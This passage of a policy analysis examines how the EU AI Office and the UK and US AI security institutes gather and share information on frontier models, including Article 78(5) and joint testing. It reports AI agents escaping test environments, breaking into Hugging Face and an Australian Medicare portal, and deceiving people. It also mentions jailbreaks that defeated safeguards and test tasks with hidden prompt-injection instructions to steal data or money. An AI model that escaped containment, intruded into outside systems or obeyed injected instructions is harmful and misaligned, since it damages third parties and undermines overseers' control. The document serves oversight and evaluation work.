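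The amendments did change the office's role in supervising AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office is now solely responsible for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and banking. The office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalty payments. Inspections could in principle produce information that no company would volunteer. However, most leading developers keep their laboratories and senior staff in the US, where EU officials cannot inspect premises without American consent.

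### The first enforcement test

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They went to providers of general-purpose models, and providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says the letters, each titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than that title suggests. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the office.

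By then the office had two specific cases to ask about. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and on 31 July Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

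On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Commissioner Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor people's use of the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the same day that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks.

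In a second round in November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). The next day Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that they had replied but refused to say how many incidents they had reported.

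The AI Office therefore has an incident count that the public does not. OpenAI and Anthropic may have given the same figures to UK AISI or CAISI, but no British or American law required them to, and an incorrect answer to either body would not expose them to an EU fine.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That implies it had not yet used Article 92 to evaluate either company's models over the incidents. It had not found either company in breach of the act or imposed a fine.

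The companies' best defence is that the incidents happened during testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act clearly does not apply to them. A Commission official replied, anonymously, that the Commission does not enforce the rules at the testing stage but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the Commission could act on the Hugging Face case because the company serves European customers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

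The official's argument is plausible as policy, since an exemption for experiments makes little sense for an attack on a company outside the laboratory. But the exemption depends on what the developer was doing, and the text contains no provision ending it when a test goes wrong. The risk assessment theory may be easier to defend if the company already had similar models on the EU market, because its duty to assess their risks applied in any case.

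The dispute also affects what the AI Office is entitled to know. Article 91 covers information necessary for assessing compliance. If the act does not apply to testing, a developer could refuse to answer questions about an accident in its laboratory, and the office would depend on developers' goodwill, as UK AISI does.

### Pace and staffing

Some critics want the Commission to move faster. In November, three European civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the British computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they called on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, to impose fines and remove models from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about, for example, test results or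 how much computing power was used.

The Hugging Face break-in became public in July, and by early December the Commission had still not opened a formal case. But it had no enforcement powers until August, and a court might overturn a decision that ignored the companies' right to reply. The shortage of technical capacity is the stronger criticism. An authority that can't test a model has to trust the developer's description of it, even if the law entitles the authority to much more.

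The Commission responds that the rules already work. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

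Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the AI safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Pisonero Hernández reports. 黃 reports that the EU also added a 38-person enforcement team on 31 July, though this may be the same increase as the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In July Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, which should be operational by 2027, and a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026 (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). In announcing these plans, she tacitly conceded part of the critics' case, because the office gained the right to test models before it had built the capacity to do so on a large scale.

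The scientific panel narrows the gap somewhat. Its members include American, British, Canadian and Australian experts, all of whom have signed a declaration of confidentiality. They serve in a personal capacity, so the office can use their expertise but cannot exchange information with their governments through them.

### What the UK and US institutes obtain by agreement

UK AISI and CAISI have fewer rights than the AI Office but often see more of the models. Companies give them access before release, when they can still change the product in response to a serious finding. The AI Office normally receives the model report only when the model comes out, and the report is written by the developer, which has reasons to present its product favourably.

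The institutes have also done far more testing than the AI Office. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, by its own count. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI counts evaluations rather than models and may have evaluated some models several times.

The institutes' biggest advantage is that they can test models without safeguards. A released model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack, so a test of the public version partly measures how well it refuses. With the safeguards off, evaluators can measure what the model is able to do, which matters because attackers may find a way around the safeguards or steal the model. UK AISI used this approach in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that two OpenAI models took over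 the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. The AI Office can read the published result, but it would have to ask the institute or OpenAI for access to examine the attempts.

CAISI can go further, because its agreements with companies support testing in classified environments. NIST says that evaluators from across the US government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Officials who know how real weapons programmes or foreign hackers operate can therefore judge whether a model's answers would help such programmes or hackers. The AI Office has no comparable source of expertise, since intelligence and defence remain largely with the member states.

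Voluntary access also has weaknesses. Companies can choose which models to submit, how long the institutes have to test them and how much to disclose about the way they work. The institutes cannot check whether a company has followed its own safety framework without the company's help. UK AISI found in September that its access can also depend on the White House.

### The dispute over Mythos

The differences became a political issue in spring 2026. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release generally. Instead it gave access to selected technology and security companies and US government agencies through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. UK AISI had tested the model, but the AI Office, which supervises such models in a market of about 450 million people, could not yet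 require Anthropic to give it access.

EU officials therefore had to negotiate. In early June they agreed with Anthropic that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access to Mythos 5, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that promotes transatlantic cooperation. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards.

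Within days, the US Commerce Department imposed its export controls on both models. Researchers had shown that carefully worded prompts could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the order required it to cut off everyone who was not a US national, including those in the US. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 30 June it restored Mythos 5 to approved US government organisations and Glasswing participants. Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards. ENISA would have regained access at that point only if it counted as a Glasswing participant.

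The German Marshall Fund reports that Anthropic later found every model it tested could produce the same demonstration attack. If so, the order cut off European users over a weakness that the two models shared with others. European authorities could not easily have checked this in June because they did not have the US government's evidence.

The AI Office's new powers would not fully prevent a repeat. The act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and a developer that offered a model only to partners in the US could argue that it had not placed the model on that market. The office may therefore have a weaker claim to see a dangerous model the more cautiously a company releases it. An EU request also cannot override a US export control. The Commission could fine a company for refusing access, but the company might reasonably choose the fine over breaking US national security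 law.

Access for ENISA would not have closed the gap either, even without the interruption. The agency supports the Commission on cybersecurity but does not enforce the AI Act, and an agreement to use a model for finding flaws in European software may not cover a full assessment of the model's risks. The AI Office would have learned more from UK AISI's test results than from a few weeks of access, if Anthropic had agreed to their release. In July, Virkkunen announced a different remedy, a European "blueprint" for deciding who gets access to advanced models and on what terms. It is also meant to be a basis for cooperation with partners abroad.

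### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) lists the breach and the Hugging Face break-in as cases of OpenAI's agents acting out of control.

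Sharing incident reports between governments might not have shortened the three-month delay, because the AI Office may well have had no report to share. The prime minister's description suggests that the breach did not cause the kind of serious harm that triggers a report under the AI Act. The damage was also in Australia, the office could not yet enforce the duty to report, and the research exemption might have applied if the agent was being tested.

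The delay would have been shorter if OpenAI had told the Australian government directly as soon as it knew. A law requiring developers to notify the victims of their agents would achieve this more reliably than an agreement between regulators, without anyone having to exchange company secrets. Developers could still only report the breaches they noticed.

Sharing would have helped if an authority in any country had received an early report. Australian officials could then have checked the portal's records, looked for stolen data and closed the weakness in June or July. They would have needed only the name of the portal, the date and a rough description of how the agent got in, not OpenAI's safety documents. The AI Office might still have had to treat the company's name as confidential.

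Other countries might have benefited more. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal in June, and the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three cases became public in July. Any one of these could look like an isolated mistake, but an authority that saw several of them together could have warned developers to check whether their test environments were really closed, and other governments to look for similar intrusions. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that Virkkunen considers such incidents often international and likely to recur. The AI Office now has the two companies' answers on how many incidents affected the EU, but it has no published procedure for alerting a non-EU government whose systems appear in those answers.

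### Who holds which information

| Type of information | Who holds it | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, if it has asked | Legal duty under Article 53 |
| Safety frameworks and full model reports | AI Office | Commitments under the Code of Practice |
| Serious incident reports | AI Office | Legal duty under Article 55 |
| Number of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and their effects in the EU | AI Office | Formal requests in 2026 |
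| Test results on unreleased models | UK AISI and CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Results from models without safeguards | UK AISI and CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Classified test results | CAISI and other US agencies | Testing in classified environments |
| Test results on Mythos | UK AISI and US agencies | Early access from Anthropic |
| Details of the Medicare breach | OpenAI and, since September 2026, the Australian government | OpenAI's own records; notification three months later |

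## With which authorities outside the EU does the AI Office already exchange information?

The AI Office exchanges information with foreign testing institutes mainly about how to test AI models. It has an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore, held a technical dialogue with the US institute in 2024, and takes part in an international network of institutes that run tests together. The EU has also signed a memorandum on AI with Canada and promised arrangements to Japan and South Korea. None of these appears to be the kind of confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) requires.

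### Singapore

The arrangement with Singapore is the most detailed. Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, and Joseph Leong, the senior official at Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), signed it on 20 November 2024. Under it, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), DG CONNECT and the AI Office cooperate with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which serves as the country's AI safety institute.

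The arrangement covers six areas: exchange of information, joint testing of general-purpose models, tools and benchmarks, technical standards, safety research, and new trends in the technology. The information exchanged is expertise and best practices, for example on evaluations and governance. Universities, think tanks and companies may join the expert exchanges. Their participation is useful for discussing test methods, but officials could hardly discuss one developer's trade secrets in front of another.

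Neither MDDI's summary nor the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) mentions confidentiality. The full text does not seem to be public, so it could still contain a confidentiality clause.

Even with such a clause, the choice of partners would cause difficulty. The Singaporean institute is a university centre, so it is a weaker candidate for a "regulatory authority" than UK AISI or CAISI, which are at least part of government departments. IMDA is a stronger candidate because it regulates telecoms and media, although it does not supervise AI models the way the AI Office does.

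Progress under the arrangement has been modest. A year after the signing, the two sides "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" it, according to MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025). They also intended to keep exploring exchanges on evaluating language models, and gave as examples a European consortium for language technologies and a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Neither example has much to do with dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. The statement may understate the technical work, since the AI Office and the Singaporean institute had by then also tested models together in the international network.

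### The United States

In April 2024 the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) briefed each other on their mandates and agreed to set up a dialogue. The Department of Commerce listed benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends as possible topics. The dialogue was part of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which ministers and commissioners discussed trade and technology policy.

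Lucilla Sioli, head of the EU AI Office, and Elizabeth Kelly, head of the US AI Safety Institute, led the first technical discussion in Washington on 11 July 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three main topics: watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good, which in practice meant weather modelling. Participants included meteorological organisations such as the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Academics and civil society groups joined the session on watermarks.

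NIST describes all this as scientific exchange and mentions no confidentiality terms. The topics did not require any, because officials can compare watermarking methods or weather models without revealing what a company has told them about an unreleased product.

The 2024 dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute is a precedent for contact between the two bodies. However, the Trade and Technology Council, which launched it, is no longer active (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, 2026), and the institute has since changed its name, leadership and mandate. In April 2026 the Commission said it was talking to the US government about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets.

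### Canada, Japan and South Korea

The EU's relations with these three countries run through "digital partnerships", broad political frameworks that also cover subjects such as semiconductors and undersea cables.

On 8 December 2025 Commissioner Virkkunen and Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI in Montréal. They signed for the EU and the Canadian government, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025). In Singapore's case, only the Commission's departments signed. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting* (2025) links the memorandum to AI adoption by smaller companies, exchanges of skilled workers, technical standards, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

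The same joint statement contains a separate, weaker commitment on safety. The AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, an abbreviation it shares with the American centre) are to deepen their engagement. More detailed cooperation on safety research is only a future possibility.

Japan has been waiting longer for an arrangement. In September 2025 the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said in Tokyo that the AI Office was exploring an administrative arrangement with Japan's AI Safety Institute (Sakamaki, 2025, *EU aims to strengthen cooperation with Japan on AI, digital regulations*). The two sides had still not signed one by 5 May 2026, when the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) referred to a shared commitment to signing a cooperation arrangement on AI research, innovation and safety. The EU-Japan Centre's *EU and Japan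 accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* (2026) also describes a commitment to conclude one.

The arrangement DG CONNECT signed with Japan that day was on online platforms. It was with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and covered illegal content, according to the ministry's *Signing of a Cooperation Arrangement* (2026). The EU-Japan joint statement describes the two as acting "in their respective capacities as enforcers" of their platform laws. It also welcomes a similar arrangement with the Japan Fair Trade Commission on competition in digital markets. The Commission also has an arrangement on online platforms with the UK's Ofcom. In these fields, DG CONNECT could find a foreign counterpart with a comparable law to enforce, whereas on AI it has so far dealt mostly with testing institutes.

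Two other parts of the EU-Japan joint statement matter for any future exchange of incident reports. The EU and Japan intend to intensify talks on extending the EU's data protection decision on Japan to the public sector. This extension would make it easier to send Japanese authorities documents containing personal data. They also plan to make more practical use of an "early warning mechanism" for semiconductor shortages, based on a 2023 administrative arrangement. DG CONNECT's cooperation with Japan therefore already includes a procedure for urgent warnings, although it covers chip supplies and not AI models.

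South Korea is at an earlier stage. In the *Joint Statement following the 11th European Union* (Council of the EU, 2026), EU and Korean leaders meeting on 10 June 2026 agreed to conclude a cooperation arrangement on AI. They mentioned AI safety and malicious use but did not say what information the arrangement would cover. They also agreed to work towards negotiations on a security of information agreement, a treaty that would let the two sides exchange classified documents. The treaty would not by itself cover developers' unclassified safety reports, which make up most of what the AI Office holds.

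South Korea could nevertheless fit Article 78(5) better than the other partners. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets a ministry investigate and fine companies, so the EU would not have to debate whether a testing institute is a regulator.

Blablová and colleagues also mention a dialogue on AI with India, under a Trade and Technology Council set up in 2022, and negotiations with the United Arab Emirates on a partnership agreement that would include AI.

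### Is any of these a confidentiality arrangement?

| Partner | Document | Information covered | Known confidentiality terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Technical dialogue, July 2024 | Watermarks, computing infrastructure, weather modelling | None |
| Singapore | Administrative arrangement, November 2024 | Expertise and best practices on AI safety, joint testing | None in the official summaries |
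| Canada | Memorandum of understanding, December 2025 | Adoption of AI, skills, standards, sandboxes | None in the joint statement |
| Japan | Cooperation arrangement, still unsigned in May 2026 | Research, innovation and AI safety | No text yet |
| South Korea | Cooperation arrangement, agreed in principle in June 2026 | Innovation and governance | No text yet |

No public evidence suggests that the Commission has concluded a confidentiality arrangement with anyone under Article 78(5). Web and news searches in December 2026, for the article in general and for Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Canada by name, found only the text of the article and commentary on it. The searches did not cover India or the smaller partners separately.

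An unpublished arrangement could still exist, because Article 78 does not require the Commission to publish its arrangements. But the Commission announced its arrangement with Singapore with a press release and a quotation from an executive vice-president. It would have had at least as much reason to announce the first arrangement allowing it to share companies' secrets, if only because those companies would want to know.

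The existing documents could still be a starting point. The Commission could add a confidentiality annex to the Singaporean arrangement, for example, or write confidentiality terms into the Japanese and Korean ones before signing them. Doing this now would be easier than reopening the texts later.

### The international network

The AI Office has its widest regular contact with foreign institutes through a network that began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US Department of Commerce named ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US was the first chair. The first meeting had three tracks, including one on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

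The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK is now its coordinator, as the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. The ten members are the same. The US remains active, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* states that CAISI will also use the network to advocate for American interests.

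NAAIMES (2026), the network's first best practice document, describes its purpose as strengthening the science behind AI evaluations. It is written for independent evaluators, including those outside government. Members completed it around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers how to choose benchmarks, get a model to perform at its best in a test, keep logs and find errors, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

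The network does not seem to have published any rules on how members should handle each other's confidential information. The closest document is a paper on what evaluators should disclose, which the Canadian institute wrote for the Seoul meeting. It recommends as much transparency as possible, but with "selective disclosure", meaning that evaluators should hold back test questions on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of how to get around a model's safeguards. The paper deals with disclosure to the public, so an institute that withholds test questions still has to decide whether to share them with the other nine members, and on what terms.

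### The joint tests

The members have tested models together at least three times, and these exercises are the best evidence of what the AI Office and its partners share.

Delegates in San Francisco reviewed the results of the first exercise, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

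The third exercise tested agents, with Singapore leading a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and UK AISI leading one on cybersecurity. The same nine members took part as in the second exercise. The US was not among them, so the AI Office has had more practice working with UK AISI than with CAISI. The office was one of only three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

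*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage strand. The participants assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Kenya wrote ten of them, and the rest came from public datasets. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send the user's money to a stranger. In a third type, following the user's request could leak sensitive information. For example, the user might ask the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which included a password.

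The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not cause real damage. The participants translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They tested two models as agents, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights, which anyone can download. Two more models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then checked the same runs. The published account refers to the four models only as A, B, C and D and does not name their developers.

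Seah and colleagues calculated a pass rate from the human annotations. They also calculated a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a human and a judging model disagreed about whether the agent had passed. They stress that they were mainly studying the method, not the models, so the AI Office could not use such results to decide whether a particular product is safe.

### Are the institutes' results comparable?

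The exercises suggest that two competent institutes could easily reach different results on the same model, because much depends on what counts as a pass. A model passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, but failed a harmless task if it refused. A very cautious model could therefore score well on the malicious tasks and badly on the harmless ones, and an institute with a different mix of the two would get a different overall score.

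Translating the tasks was fairly simple, but the tools consisted of code, so the participants had to discuss which parts programmers in each country would normally write in their own language. One of the two models used to judge the conversations officially supported only English, although the conversations were in nine languages. Tools simulated by a language model gave varying answers, so the participants wrote those tools by hand to keep the test the same in every language.

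The problem remains when humans judge the results. After the exercise, Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller joint test on data leaks with more realistic tasks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that the earlier exercise had shown agents struggling with sensitive data even in harmless tasks. It adds that automated and human assessments may differ because people disagree about a task and its context. For instance, whether an agent should email a customer list to a colleague depends on what the colleague is allowed to see.

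In the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore ran the main tests itself and sent the other participants instructions for annotating the results, while France and South Korea added variations of their own. This made the results more consistent, but the strand did not fully test what happens when each institute uses its own laboratory. The cybersecurity strand came closer to testing this, because three members ran evaluations. Its report separately analyses changes to the prompts and bugs in the virtual machines (the simulated computers that the agents attacked), either of which can alter a score even if the model stays the same.

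The network has since tried to reduce these differences. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise as an effort to align the participants' approaches. The best practice document recommends paying attention to the settings used to run a model and the criteria used to score it. If every institute recorded these in the same way, an outsider could at least see why two results differed.

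A test result from abroad is therefore of limited use to the AI Office without details of how the test was run. Suppose UK AISI told the office that a model had completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the office's own test of the same model gave 40%. The office would need to know the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rules before it could say which figure better reflected the risk. Some of these details would be unpublished test material, at level 2 of the sensitivity scale, so an agreement to share only results would not be enough.

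### How far up the scale does exchange go?

The AI Office and its partners exchange published methods (level 1). The joint tests also involve a mild form of level 2 exchange, since participants worked on adapted tasks, translations and annotation guides before publishing anything. It is mild because most of the tasks were already public, and leaking a translated question about phishing would do far less harm than leaking a secret test on biological weapons.

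The exercises also involve level 3, because at least some participants must know which models they tested. But the developers' public descriptions suggest that the models were already on the market. An institute that tests such a model through ordinary access produces its own findings and reveals nothing the developer submitted in confidence. This probably explains why the AI Office can take part without an arrangement under Article 78(5). The office would be in a different position if it shared results from a test it had ordered under Article 92, or a passage from a model report.

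There is no public sign that the AI Office exchanges information at level 4 or above with any authority outside the EU, although officials may talk informally and confidential exchanges seldom leave a public record.

Australia and the EU both belong to the network, which met in Seoul after the Medicare breach but before the Australian government learned of it. The meeting was about evaluation methods. Perhaps no member knew about the breach by then, but a member that did would have had no published procedure for raising it.

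At a conference in the autumn, Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, citing agents that had escaped their environments and deceived people over the summer (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU has also backed proposals for a new international monitoring body. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation, but a procedure for warning other governments about incidents would not require anyone to adopt the EU's rules.

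## How do the UK and US institutes share information with each other?

UK AISI and CAISI can share information under a memorandum of understanding from April 2024. UK AISI has used it to pass on test results for an unreleased model, which goes further than any known exchange between the AI Office and a foreign authority. But each institute gets most of its information from companies, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly interrupted the flow to UK AISI just by asking two companies to wait.

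### The 2024 memorandum

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). The full text does not seem to be public, but the UK government published a summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

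According to the summary, the two institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, and to carry out technical research together. They would also jointly test at least one publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They would share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

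The reference to contracts matters most in practice, because the institutes' agreements with developers determine what they may pass on. Suppose a developer let UK AISI test a model on condition that the findings went only to the company and to British ministers. The memorandum would not override that condition, so UK AISI would need the company's permission before sending the findings to CAISI. The reference to national laws also restricts the sharing of classified findings, which CAISI could send only through the channels that the two governments use for classified information.

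The memorandum is almost certainly not binding. The summary does not state the memorandum's legal status, but British governments normally use memorandums of understanding for commitments they do not want to be legally enforceable, and the word "intend" is typical of such texts. The firmest wording is about other countries. The two governments "remain committed" to developing similar partnerships elsewhere, and the UK has since made agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway. Donelan told Parliament about the memorandum two weeks after signing it, in the written statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). She said it would allow an "interoperable programme of work", roughly meaning that each institute could use and understand the other's tests.

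The summary contains no rules on storing the other side's information, using it for other purposes or passing it to third parties. It also sets no deadlines and does not oblige either side to warn the other of an incident. The full text may contain some of these rules. If it does not, the institutes must rely on their countries' secrecy laws, their contracts with developers and trust between officials.

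### Tests of unreleased models

The first known transfer of results was from the UK institute to the US institute. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that UK AISI had tested the model before release and shared the results with the US institute under the memorandum. The US institute did not yet have a testing agreement with Anthropic, so the exchange gave it results it had no arrangement to obtain itself. Anthropic evidently did not object, since it publicised the exchange.

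The US institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, giving it access to their major new models before and after release. It also said it planned to give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with UK AISI, so both companies knew from the start that the two governments' testers would be talking to each other.

The institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and o1 before OpenAI released it that December. This went beyond the memorandum, which mentioned only a joint test of a publicly accessible model.

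The institutes' report on their joint testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, describes separate but complementary tests. The US institute tested the model on biology, including how much it improved when it could use software for analysing DNA and proteins. Both institutes tested its hacking and software development abilities and its safeguards.

In the hacking tests, the model solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 public challenges. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them its own unpublished ones, and reported results by difficulty. The model solved 36% of those at the level UK AISI called "cybersecurity apprentice". The two figures come from different sets of challenges, so their similarity does not confirm either result. The results on safeguards were easier to compare. Both institutes tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its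 safeguards, and found that they usually worked. Because the two teams reached this conclusion separately, the evidence for it is stronger than either result alone.

The report on o1 followed in December 2024. It covered hacking, biology and software development but not safeguards. o1 solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of the models the US institute compared it with solved 35%.

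The institutes published their general methods and overall scores but withheld UK AISI's private challenges. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but the public cannot tell from the report whether the company changed anything as a result. Both reports caution that the tests were preliminary and were not a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

For these tests, each company had to give both institutes access to its model and agree to let them compare findings and publish some of them. A joint test of this kind is a fairly easy form of sharing, because each government gets most of the sensitive material directly from the company that owns it. The June 2024 transfer was legally more demanding, because one government passed on what a company had allowed it to learn.

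### After the renaming

When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that it had always focused on security, but Fortune noted that it had also studied social questions, such as whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in emergency services.

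Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) criticises the British change as an alignment with Washington's new priorities, and notes that both countries refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a Paris summit that year. The article goes too far in describing both institutes as working only on security, since UK AISI still studies manipulation and human control of AI. But the alignment probably helped to preserve the relationship, because a British institute focused on bias would have had little to discuss with an American one ordered to focus on weapons and hacking.

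Neither government appears to have ended the 2024 memorandum, and a renamed body normally keeps its predecessor's arrangements. In September 2025 the two governments signed the broader Technology Prosperity Deal. Under the deal, the institutes were to work together on measurement, standards and understanding the most capable models, and to exchange staff. In December the press reported that the US had suspended the deal because of trade disputes. CAISI still hosted the international network's San Diego meeting that month, so the dispute did not end technical contact.

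The institutes continued to work with the same companies. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had found security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user, and how UK AISI had tested safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic described similar work by both institutes on its own safeguards. In these cases each institute reported to the company, which then described the work of both in one account. The institutes do not seem to have published another joint report on a named, unreleased model since the one on o1. The US also did not take part in the international network's second and third joint tests.

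The institutes may be exchanging as much as before, even though they publish less together. By 2026 their work dealt more with hacking and weapons, which gave them more reason to keep results private. However, the best public evidence of direct exchange dates from 2024, under a different American president and a different British government.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In summer 2026, British access to frontier models looked secure. Kanishka Narayan, newly promoted to the cabinet as AI minister, told the journalist Sandle that UK AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model. He added that the government would consider regulation if that came to seem a better way to keep this access.

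In June, the US had already used export controls to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the White House called participation voluntary. In an analysis that month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an international affairs think tank, warned that it was unclear whether the UK would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

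Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model is designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences and has relaxed safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to approved partners. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to the UK institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

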